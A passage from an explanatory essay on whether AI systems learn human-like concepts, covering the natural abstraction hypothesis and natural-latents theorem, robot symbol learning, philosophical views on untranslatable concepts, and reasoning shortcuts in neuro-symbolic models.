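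The hypothesis allows for minds that use different concepts. A tribe on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien who didn't care about anything on Earth's surface would probably have no concept of trees. Wentworth claims that needs and values affect which abstractions a mind picks, but not which ones are available. The available ones are also roughly discrete, so there is no concept only slightly different from that of a tree. Wentworth compares this to sorting points on a graph into clusters. One method might find six clusters and another three, but no sensible method would find something a tenth of the way between the two.

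If this is right, a machine could identify which concept a person meant from a few examples. It would also explain why people who first saw wood under a microscope concluded that trees are made of cells, rather than that they had been looking at something other than trees.

### When one model's concepts translate into another's

The strongest formal result so far is a theorem in *Natural Latents*. A latent variable is a quantity that a model posits to explain its observations and does not observe directly, as a doctor posits an infection to explain a fever and a cough. Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who express their uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Each has learned a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂, which might be two parts of the world separated in space or time. The models, M_A and M_B, make the same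 predictions:

P(X₁, X₂ | M_A) = P(X₁, X₂ | M_B)

But Alice explains what she observes with a latent Λ_A, which may be quite different from Bob's latent Λ_B. The philosopher Quine popularised the worry that this could always happen, because models with identical predictions can have radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out hers.

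Two conditions matter. The first is mediation, which both agents' latents must satisfy:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once you know Λ, observing X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. The second is redundancy:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

This means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. A natural latent is one that satisfies both conditions.

For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate chunks of a gas at an even temperature in a fixed container. The temperature is approximately a natural latent. You could measure it in either chunk, and once you know it, the motions of the molecules in one chunk don't help you predict those in the other. A smaller summary, such as whether the gas is above 50°C, satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the chunks still share information about the exact temperature. A record of every molecule in the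 first chunk satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because you couldn't reconstruct it from the second chunk.

The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if her latent is natural. The proof is short in the exact case.

1. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But by redundancy they are always equal, since both are Alice's latent. Two quantities can be both independent and always equal only if neither varies. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has just one value, which makes it a function of his.
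2. Conversely, suppose Alice has her guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, because once you know X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry exactly the same information.

Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow for errors. They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits: the result of a fair coin flip has one bit, and something already known has none. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either observation leaves about Alice's latent, and let ε_med measure how far Bob's latent is from making the observations independent. Then

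H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in the translation. The bound on the translation error gets worse as the number of separate observables grows, so grouping many observations into two large batches improves it.

Wentworth and Lorell describe these as the most general conditions that guarantee translation, "absent further constraints". The qualification matters because the second half of the proof uses an odd Bob, who explains two observations by memorising one of them. A Bob with limited memory might not be able to do that, so a weaker condition might be enough. If a concept fails the test, Alice has no guarantee that she can translate it for every possible Bob, but she may still be able to translate it for the Bobs she is likely to meet.

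The theorem also suggests why minds might converge. A natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation. A system that has to predict one part of the world from another, with limited room to store or transmit what it knows, therefore has a reason to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. Wentworth and Lorell offer this informal argument as an expectation about what such systems will tend to do.

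### A coin in two batches

Suppose someone flips a coin in two batches without knowing its bias, which is its chance of landing heads. If you know the bias, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Whether it satisfies redundancy depends on the size of the batches. For a fair coin, the share of heads in a batch of n flips has a standard error of √(0.25/n). With 1,000 flips this is about 0.016, so either batch gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. With 10 flips it is about 0.16, so one batch might easily have three heads when the other has six.

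To put numbers on the guarantee, Wentworth and Lorell use a simpler quantity, which is in effect whether at least half of the first batch came up heads. They assume that every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees only the second batch of 1,000 can nearly always give the right answer, and is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Most of that comes from coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the answer to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The same calculation for batches of 10 gives a much worse result:

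| Flips per batch | Standard error, fair coin | Uncertainty left by the other batch | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.058 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.52 bits | 1.04 bits |

The answer to a yes-or-no question never has more than one bit of uncertainty, so a limit of 1.04 bits guarantees nothing. (A more careful version of the proof halves both limits in this example, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty for the small batches.)

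Neither quantity is exactly a natural latent, even with 1,000 flips. "At least half heads" fails mediation because, if the first batch had 900 heads, you should expect about 900 in the second, not 600. The bias fails redundancy because no finite batch reveals it to every decimal place. Rounding the bias doesn't quite solve the problem. If Alice rounds it to the nearest tenth, either batch will usually tell her the rounded value, but the batches still share information. For example, 660 and 740 heads both fit a rounded bias of 0.7, but a coin that gave 660 the first time is unlikely to give 740 the second. If she rounds to the nearest thousandth, the batches become almost independent, but 1,000 flips aren't enough to determine the last digit. More flips would let her round more finely, but she would still face the same tradeoff at a smaller scale.

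An earlier version of the theory avoided this by letting a latent keep some randomness, but its guarantees were messier. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever such a latent exists, one without randomness exists too. They later withdrew the proof because of a fatal flaw, leaving the question open.

### Equal predictions

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about everything else. An AI that knows far more chemistry than its user could still share the user's predictions about when a kettle will boil. But the error bound covers only failures of mediation and redundancy, so it does not cover an AI whose predictions about the kettle are even slightly better than the user's.

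A more serious problem is that two latents can agree perfectly under shared predictions and still be different concepts. If the dishwasher robot and its owner had both modelled a world with only their original 40 cups and bowls, "cup" and "thing with a handle" would always have had the same value. Each would be a function of the other, so the translation would be perfect by the theorem's standard, but it would fail as soon as the owner bought the Japanese tea cups. The theorem can therefore show that two concepts cover the same cases within the range of the shared predictions, but not that they will extend to new cases the same way.

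The agents also have to divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and critics have pointed out since 2023 that the choice of division can change what counts as redundant. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If Alice describes them by their two positions, either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But if she describes them by their center of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, only the center of mass reveals the side, so it is no longer redundant. Wentworth replies that the world has a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally and a mind's senses take in one place at a time. That seems right for a camera or an eye, but it is less clear for a language model, whose observations are pieces of text.

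### A function is not yet a concept

In the theorem, translation means only that a function from one latent to the other exists, and that function might be extremely hard to compute. Cryptographers rely on scrambling rules that lose no information but that nobody can undo in practice, and a machine's latent could in principle be related to ours in the same way. Wentworth agreed in 2023 that the results then available did not address how a mind encodes its abstractions, and the 2025 theorem is also only about information.

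Like the odd Bob from the proof, a robot that only stored a photograph of everything it saw could satisfy mediation. If "cup" were a natural latent, it would be a function of the stored photographs. But the robot would have no symbol for cups and would draw no conclusions from something being a cup. Showing a match therefore also requires evidence of how the system uses the information.

### Concepts that may not qualify

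Some sets of observations have no natural latent. Three flips of a biased coin have none, because the bias can't be estimated well enough from a single flip. According to Wentworth and Lorell, two observations have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be worked out with certainty from either observation, and the two are independent once you know that quantity. They expect most interesting cases to be approximate.

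Everyday concepts fit these conditions unevenly. You can't tell a dog from a cat by looking at one atom, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. A larger piece, such as a face or a patch of fur, is often enough. But a precisely built machine may have no small part that reveals what the whole is doing. Wentworth has acknowledged this as an open problem. One idea was to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the parts reveal the concept, but simple versions of this fail on artificial counterexamples.

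General knowledge about dogs has to come from many dogs, because any one dog might have three legs. Two random groups of a thousand dogs would give roughly the same picture of what dogs are usually like, just as two large batches of coin flips would give roughly the same share of heads. The comparison with coins also suggests that most mismatches between an AI's concepts and human ones will come from borderline cases, such as the odd-looking vessels in Labov's study.

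Concepts such as justice are harder still. One reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that a natural concept should depend mostly on the thing it describes, which is plausible for trees, but that our idea of justice probably also depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. The same reader suggested that an unnatural category could become natural if influential people acted on it, and Wentworth agreed. For example, thousands of police officers and judges apply the same laws, so anyone trying to predict how people behave would have to learn those laws. This argument works for laws as people enforce them, but it doesn't obviously extend to what people think the law ought to be.

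### Whether our words name natural latents

The theorem doesn't mention people or words. Even if the whole theorem applied to an AI and its user, someone would still have to show that a word like "cup" names a natural latent, and specify over which parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to do this work. Human-compatibility therefore remains a conjecture, and the conjecture is harder to state precisely if, as Marti and colleagues report, two people often have different concepts of the same animal.

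Another reader of the 2021 essay gave an example from navigation. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage between two islands by imagining a third and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this third island was an emergency refuge, though it may not exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above, although both groups were people dealing with the same ocean.

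Wentworth can answer that the sailors and the mapmakers chose different abstractions from the same set, as people with and without snow do. But this makes the hypothesis less helpful. Another reader distinguished a "useful" version, on which the world offers a manageable number of good abstractions, from a "unique" version, on which everyone ends up with the same ones. Only the unique version implies that an AI will use our concepts without further effort. On the useful version, somebody has to check which concepts the AI learned. The dishwasher robot, for example, may have learned "thing with a handle" instead of "cup", since both are good abstractions.

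### Different goals, different concepts

One objection, raised in 2024, uses a six-by-six board on which an agent can turn any square black or white. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A second scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Both see the same board, have the same abilities and lack the memory to treat each square separately. The first will probably develop concepts for the top and bottom halves, and the second for the rim and the middle, so their concepts seem to come from their goals rather than from the board.

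A defender can reply that if both agents were on the same board, each would have to predict the other's next move and so would have a reason to learn the other's categories. An AI that works among people has a similar reason to learn ours. Wentworth adds that a system could do without natural abstractions only with vastly more computing power or data, and that very capable systems will be able to use nearly all of them.

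I find this reply stronger for concepts an AI needs to predict people than for concepts it uses to pursue its own goals. The reply also changes what the hypothesis predicts.

An AI that can learn human concepts might use them only to predict us and rely on other concepts for its own plans. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be largely alien, but allows that it might share our concept of an electron.

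### How far the research has got

The theory has also drawn criticism for claiming too much. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), Nate Soares credited Wentworth with good intuitions but was unimpressed by the technical ideas. Wentworth conceded that extending the results to finite approximations had been harder than expected, but doubted that this fully explained the disagreement. The error bound in the 2025 theorem partly answers the criticism, since it applies to finite batches of observations.

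Experiments have lagged behind the mathematics. Wentworth originally planned to build a program that would find the natural abstractions in any environment, then run it on the real world and check whether people recognized the results. Critics complained in 2023 that two years had passed without a major test. Wentworth answered that small experiments on image-recognition networks had been a useful guide, and that it was too early for a decisive test because the theory did not yet specify exactly what to measure. The field is also small, with an estimated equivalent of one to ten people working on it full time, according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research.

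## The case that an AI's abstractions will be its own

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis focus on the learner rather than the world. An abstraction keeps the information that matters to its user and drops the rest. What matters depends on the user's goals and on what it can sense, do and remember. An AI that differs from people in these respects has a reason to form different abstractions, even in the same environment.

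Language models have very different senses from ours. A person can look at a tree, but a model receives only tokens. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* points out that one common system has four separate tokens for "tree", depending on whether the word is capitalized and whether a space precedes it. An oak, a family tree and a decision tree all share those four tokens. Models cope well with this, but they have to learn groupings that people get from sight. Memory and goals matter too. A system that could store every case separately would have little need for categories, and the two agents on the six-by-six board would group its squares differently because they score points for different patterns.

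### Symbols that come from skills

The most exact result comes from *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018), a study of which symbols a robot needs to plan its actions. The robot has a set of skills, such as opening a door, and its sensors report its situation as a long list of numbers, called a state. Before acting, it has to work out whether it can carry out a whole sequence of skills.

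In this framework a symbol names a set of states and comes with a test for whether the current state belongs to the set. Two kinds of set matter for planning:

- The initiation set of a skill, I(skill), contains every state in which the robot can start it.
- The image of a set X, Im(X, skill), contains every state the robot might end up in after using the skill from somewhere in X.

Suppose the robot starts somewhere in a set Z and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. It can be certain of carrying out the plan if and only if

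Z ⊆ I(skill 1) and Im(Z, skill 1) ⊆ I(skill 2)

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Each further skill adds one more check. So if the robot has a symbol for where each skill can start, and can work out where each skill leads, it can evaluate any plan. Konidaris and colleagues argue that it also needs these things, because any other correct test would have to express the same conditions.

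Computing the image can be arbitrarily hard, but many skills end in much the same place wherever they begin, so each of these needs only one symbol for its end states. "Walk through the door you are facing" is an exception because different doors lead to different rooms, but the robot can treat going through each door as a separate skill.

Two robots in the same room may need different symbols if they have different skills. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot whose skills take it to the middle of a wall, so it needs symbols like "at the left wall". A robot that instead follows the walls and stops at corners and doors needs symbols like "in the lower left corner".

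The theorem is about what a planner must be able to express, and it doesn't show that a neural network trained to act will form these sets. The version above covers only plans that are certain to work, but Konidaris and colleagues handle uncertain outcomes by replacing the sets with probability distributions.

### Flat, airtight tops

Suppose the dishwasher robot lifts things with a suction pad, which needs a flat, airtight surface to seal against. The initiation set of its lifting skill then cuts across the owner's concept of a cup:

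| Object on the rack | Is it a cup? | Can the robot lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mug with a flat base, upside down | Yes | Yes |
| The same mug, right way up | Yes | No |
| Tea cup with a rounded base, upside down | Yes | No |
| Jar with its lid on | No | Yes |
| Chopping board, lying flat | No | Yes |
| Colander, upside down | No | No |

Suppose the robot can also turn things over, and has to clear a rack of upright cups by turning each one over and lifting it. If its only symbol for these objects is "cup", the starting set includes the tea cups. The first check succeeds because the robot can turn over any cup, but the second fails because the image includes upside-down tea cups, which the robot can't lift by their rounded bases. If the robot starts instead from "has a flat, airtight base", both checks succeed, and the plan works for bowls with such a base as well as for mugs.

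The owner's concept also fits this account. People can drink from anything that holds liquid and has a rim that suits the mouth. That category is close to "cup", though it also includes glasses. If the robot had to serve coffee as well, it would need a symbol for upright, open, watertight vessels. Its symbols would then be closer to its owner's concepts, though the new one could also apply to a vase.

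A defender of natural abstractions can accept all of this. A flat, airtight top is as real as a cup, and Wentworth claims only that an agent's needs determine which of the abstractions available in the world it uses. The example therefore counts against the "unique" version of the hypothesis but not the "useful" one. The mismatch is also only partial, since the owner can easily learn what the robot's symbol means.

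### A robot that needs the light off

Konidaris and colleagues tested their method on a physical robot named Anathema Device, which learned symbols from its own sensor readings. It had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard with a light inside. The robot needed to see printed markers to handle the bottle in the cupboard, but the light washed them out. So it learned that it could pick up the bottle from the cupboard only with the light off, whereas most people would want the light on.

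The robot had no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". The bottle could be in only three places, so if it wasn't in the cooler or the gripper, it had to be in the cupboard. Using the symbols it had, the robot took 5 milliseconds to find a plan for moving the bottle to the cupboard. In that plan, the robot would turn the light off before opening the cupboard, because the open door would block the switch.

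Konidaris and colleagues could easily recognise most of the learned symbols, though, as conditions such as "cupboard open" or "not holding anything", with some noise. This isn't surprising, because the robot came with skills for opening, switching and picking up, which people also use in kitchens. But the symbols don't fully match human concepts, because each belongs to one task. *Learning Portable Representations*, a later paper, describes this as a major shortcoming. A symbol for "open" learned from this cupboard would not extend to the next one.

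### From dogs to "easy to understand"

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) predicts that the size of the mismatch will depend on the kind of concept. Once an AI can reliably recognise dogs, there may be no better features to use than the ones people use, so a more capable AI would not necessarily have a stranger concept of a dog. In physics and mathematics, however, people keep replacing their concepts with better ones. We have concepts in fundamental physics that the ancient Greeks lacked, but not many new ones for dogs. A more capable AI would probably take this process further than we have. It would also invent concepts for particular purposes, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

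Developing new concepts takes computing power, and they can be slower to use, which might hold an AI back. For example, quantum mechanics would be a slow way to calculate the path of a cannonball. But a better concept can also make a hard problem easy, and according to the essay, these drawbacks will probably matter less as AI advances.

Yudkowsky put the case for mismatch most strongly in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In 2024 he gave a more graded view. He expected some overlap in concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, less in concepts that concern possible actions, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a person's idea of "easy to understand"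 depends on effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective too.

This ordering is consistent with the work of Konidaris and colleagues, in which the robot's symbols reflect its own abilities. But Yudkowsky was stating an expectation and had no experiment to support the larger claim.

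In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for the smallest change of belief that would lead to most of Yudkowsky's conclusions. Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If human concepts had no short and reliable translation into an AI's internal terms, users could not rely on the AI to interpret instructions as they meant them. Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable in that case, but gives Yudkowsky only about a 10–20% chance of being right about the concepts.

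Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagree more about other questions. He doubts that current training methods could reliably make an AI pursue what its builders intend, even if a short translation existed. Wentworth later agreed that an AI won't use the concept "easy to understand" as people do, but suggested that it might still need the human version to predict people. The two disagree less about concepts than the 2022 quotation suggests.

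### Predicting people without sharing their concepts

Wentworth also described an imaginary AI that simulates the world as quantum fields. It could predict what people would say about cups, but no step of its reasoning would use the concept of a cup. It could pass a written exam by simulating the examiner.

One reader objected that such an AI could easily work out what people mean by a word like "company", because it could predict what they would call one. Another answered that this works only while there is a person to predict, and that an AI acting with nobody present to judge has to rely on its own stand-in for human judgment, which may extend to new cases differently. In principle, then, an AI could predict people without sharing their concepts. However, Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such a system, and a real AI has to summarise because it lacks the computing power for the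 simulation. The natural abstraction hypothesis relies on that need to summarise.

A participant in the same discussion argued that our picture of the world produces a certain amount of error, so an AI that needs far less error may have to use different concepts. All sufficiently accurate AIs might even arrive at the same ones, in which case Wentworth would be right that minds converge but wrong that they converge on human concepts. Such an AI could still understand people by modelling their flawed picture of the world alongside its own. For instance, it would need a concept of a tree that includes convincing fakes to predict what people will call a tree, and another that excludes them to predict what will grow.

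### More distinctions than descriptions

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) go further and ask whether language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Their formal argument compares the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions.

Take the activations at one point in a network as its state, and suppose that each activation can have unlimited decimal places, so there are infinitely many states. A property such as "the network is representing Paris" picks out a set of them. A description is a finite string of characters, and all such strings fit in one endless list, with the shortest first. The argument then has three steps:

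1. Let D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on be the properties that these descriptions pick out, and choose a different state for each: s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on.
2. Define a new property P. State s₁ has P exactly when it lacks D₁, state s₂ has P exactly when it lacks D₂, and so on. No other state has P.
3. P differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so no description on the list picks it out.

The mathematician Georg Cantor devised this method, which shows that there are more sets of states than descriptions. (The recipe for P is not on the list either. It depends on what every description in the language means, and the language can't express that about itself without contradiction.)

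Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2^N possible properties. In principle, a list of its states could describe any property, but most of the lists would be impossibly long. Even ten on-off units have 1,024 states and about 1.8 × 10^308 properties. An alphabet of 30 characters gives only about 5 × 10^147 strings of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one property in 10^160 can have a description that short.

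Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states, and ten light switches would have just as many. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this, and count something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity and takes part in the network's computation. Their argument shows only that xeno-representations could exist, and they say that whether trained models use any is an empirical question.

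Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description, and an actual network is a finite program, so any distinction it computes has a finite description, even if that description is just the network's own code and parameters. A xeno-representation would therefore have to be something people can describe but not grasp, perhaps because the description is billions of numbers long, and a counting argument can't show whether a network contains one.

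Pierucci and colleagues expect considerable overlap with human concepts in models that learn from human text. But they warn that researchers usually start with a property people can name and then search for it, so it is unsurprising that they find familiar concepts. The alternative is to look for a structure that recurs across contexts and changes the model's behavior when altered, but that people cannot label consistently. Their examples of such structures are hypothetical.

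### Lions, emeralds and rabbits

Philosophers had argued about foreign concepts long before anyone built a language model. Their best-known examples support quite different claims.

Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), follows an observation about travellers. Someone can master the language of a country with strange traditions and still not understand its people, because understanding takes a shared way of life as well as shared words. Taken literally, the remark means we would understand nothing the lion said, but Wittgenstein gave no argument for so complete a failure, and we do share eating and sleeping with lions. A language model is nearly the reverse case, since it uses our words but shares very little of our way of life.

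Nelson Goodman's 1955 example of "grue" supports the case for a partial mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words give conflicting predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Whether a definition needs a date depends on the starting vocabulary, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need one to define "green". Goodman thought we prefer "green" because we have a history of successful predictions with it. An AI without that history might generalise differently, just as "thing with a handle" and "cup" stopped picking out the same objects when the tea cups arrived. But "grue" is easy to understand once someone defines it, so the mismatch need not prevent communication.

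Quine's 1960 argument about translation, if it is right, undermines the whole idea of a match between concepts, so it supports neither a partial nor a total mismatch. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the linguist can make either translation fit everything the speaker says by changing the translation of other words, such as "same". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. He also held that even all the physical facts would not settle the choice, so on his view looking inside a network would not settle it either. The argument applies to two English speakers as much as to a person and an AI.

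In 1974, Donald Davidson argued against the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts. He thought we can get evidence that a creature has concepts only by interpreting what it does, which requires finding most of its beliefs true by our own standards. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to say it had concepts. Davidson was also wary of claims that concepts partly differ, because nothing forces us to attribute a disagreement to different concepts rather than different beliefs. If a robot never serves coffee in a tea cup, it may have an odd concept of a cup, or it may believe that tea cups leak.

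Pierucci and colleagues offer a possible way to avoid Davidson's objection, because researchers can locate an internal structure and measure its effects without translating it. Davidson could answer that having effects is not enough to make a structure a concept.

A reader of Wentworth's essay made a more practical case against total mismatch. An AI with no grasp of our concepts couldn't read our physics books, so it would have to rebuild science through slow experiments. The reader added that an AI able to understand our science could probably understand our values too. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so if Yudkowsky is right that the concept of an electron is easier to share than reflective concepts.

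### Human data at human scale

Different neural networks often develop similar representations, which may seem odd if abstractions depend so much on the learner. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *An Ontology of Representations* offers a more modest explanation, that the networks learn from the same people.

Vision models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, and language models learn from text about the same sorts of things. If both develop a concept of a car, they may have learned what is common to the ways people photograph and describe cars. The data also cover objects in a narrow range of sizes. ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, includes dogs and chairs but no quarks or galaxies. Networks also share design features that favour simple solutions. Edge detectors recur in different vision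 models, but they are close to the mathematically best way to encode an image, so they provide little evidence about concepts like "dog".

The obvious objection is that an AI could learn from everything at once, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. The essay replies that people designed all the instruments and chose what to record. This seems weak, because instruments often reveal things their makers did not expect, as when Galileo's telescope revealed Jupiter's moons. The essay's better reply is that physicists use different concepts at different scales, and their theories do not always merge smoothly, so more data might produce a patchwork of concepts instead of a single set.

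One reader answered that shared data can't be the whole explanation. They reported that a signal based on which things occur together carried over between text and gene-expression data, raising a score from 0.534, close to chance, to 0.902 out of 1. This suggests that the world constrains what systems learn, but a method can work in two fields without finding the same concepts in both. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a related worry that claims about convergence shift from an engineer's sense of "representation" to a philosopher's.

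For today's language models, both explanations predict considerable overlap with human concepts. They differ on what happens when training depends less on human material. If the overlap comes from the data, it could shrink. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, who first trained agents to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for success at a task. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted from ordinary language. This is evidence about the messages, though, and the agents' internal concepts may have changed less.

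## Why correct answers do not fix what a symbol means

Engineers usually train a system to give correct answers and let it form whatever symbols produce them. The dishwasher robot put its first 40 objects in the right places using a symbol for handles, and a few Japanese tea cups, which have no handles, exposed the mistake. More data doesn't always expose such mistakes, because on some tasks a system can get every possible case right while its symbols have the wrong meanings.

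Researchers have studied this problem most precisely in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with rules that people write. In their July 2026 overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a solution whose answers are accurate and obey the rules but whose symbols stand for the wrong things.

These systems work in two steps. A network called the concept extractor turns an input, such as a photograph, into symbols, and fixed rules then turn the symbols into a label. For example, given pictures of a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 5, the extractor should output the symbols 4 and 5, which the rule adds to get 9. Engineers usually supply only the label, 9, because labelling every symbol is expensive. Training on the label alone does not require the symbol "4" to mean 4, since the extractor could output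 3 and 6 instead and the rule would still give 9.

### Exclusive-or and addition

The smallest case has two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1. The extractor processes each picture separately, in the same way, and outputs the symbol 0 or 1 for each. It can do this in four ways: name both digits correctly, swap their names, call everything 0, or call everything 1.

Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Or suppose it is their sum. For the four possible pairs of pictures, in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, the system would give these labels:

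| How the extractor names the digits | Exclusive-or | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| With 0 and 1 swapped | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Everything as 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Everything as 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

Exclusive-or labels record only whether two digits differ, so they fit both the intended assignment and the one that swaps 0 and 1. More examples of the same task couldn't tell the two assignments apart, because the labels already cover every pair of digits. Only the intended assignment fits the sums, because two pictures of 0 must add up to 0 and the swapped assignment would give 2.

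This result depends on the extractor processing each picture separately. An extractor that takes in both pictures at once can relabel whole pairs. The pairs 00 and 11 have the same exclusive-or, so it can label each as either 00 or 11, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The same goes for 01 and 10, so 4 × 4 = 16 assignments fit the exclusive-or labels. The sum also becomes ambiguous, because four assignments fit it, including one that swaps the left and right digits.

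### Counting the shortcuts

It is possible to count the shortcuts in a task before training anything. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived the formula, which the 2026 overview gives in this form:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

In this formula, g is a true combination of symbol values, such as (0, 1). The assignment α maps each true combination to the one the extractor outputs, and the rule β maps a combination to a label. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the assignment gives the right label for every combination in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all the assignments the extractor could learn, and the final −1 removes the intended one. For exclusive-or, the count is 2 − 1 = 1 if the extractor processes the pictures separately and 16 − 1 = 15 if it processes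 them together.

The formula assumes that the rules are correct, that the true symbols contain everything that determines the label, that each input has exactly one correct set of symbols, and that each set leads to exactly one label. It counts only assignments that always treat the same combination in the same way, not those that mix several answers at random. If the count is zero, another theorem rules out the mixtures too, provided that spreading probability across combinations with different labels can't make the system more certain of its answer. Any network that fits unlimited data as well as possible must then have the intended symbols.

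When the count is above zero, the labels don't favor the intended symbols over a shortcut, so a network could learn either. In practice, shortcuts are common in standard benchmarks, and they appeared in the 2023 experiments even when the training sets were large and unbiased.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) proves that checking whether a set of rules leaves only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The paper also shows that it isn't enough to check that swapping any two names would break a rule. Suppose the symbols are three positions on a dial, and the label is the number of clockwise steps from one position to another. Swapping two names gives wrong labels, but moving every name one place around the dial leaves all the labels correct.

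### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that has to decide from a dashboard photograph whether to stop. The rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise to go. Suppose the extractor turns on its "red light" symbol for both red lights and pedestrians, and never turns on "pedestrian". The car still makes the right decision every time, because the rule is to stop for either one.

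There are many such shortcuts. If M combinations of symbols lead to the same label, an unrestricted extractor can shuffle or merge them in M^M ways. With two symbols, three of the four combinations mean "stop", so 3^3 = 27 assignments fit, and 26 of them are unintended. The overview also describes a version with a third symbol, for a green light. Seven of the eight combinations then mean "stop" and one means "go", so 7^7 = 823,543 assignments fit, even if the training data include every combination.

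The error appears when the rules change. Suppose engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance, which may drive through a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are in the way. Someone steps into the road, but the extractor turns on only "red light" and leaves "pedestrian" off, so the ambulance drives on under the new rule. The same photograph with the same symbols gave the right answer under the old rule.

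The car's explanations would also be wrong from the start, since it would give a red light as the reason for stopping on a street without one. Engineers who tried to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians would be proving something about the wrong symbol.

Some shortcuts are much less serious than the car's. An extractor that swaps 0 and 1 still has a separate symbol for each digit, so anyone who notices can swap the names back. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a translation between two sets of symbols sound if each translated symbol still applies to the same objects. The swap has a sound translation, but the car's shortcut does not, because none of its symbols applies only to pedestrians. An AI that invents its own symbols has no names to get wrong, so merged concepts are the greater worry.

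Finding a translation still requires labelled examples, and Barbiero and colleagues point out that agreement on those examples doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. Checking every input is impossible in practice, because there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white pictures of just 10 by 10 pixels.

### What each remedy removes

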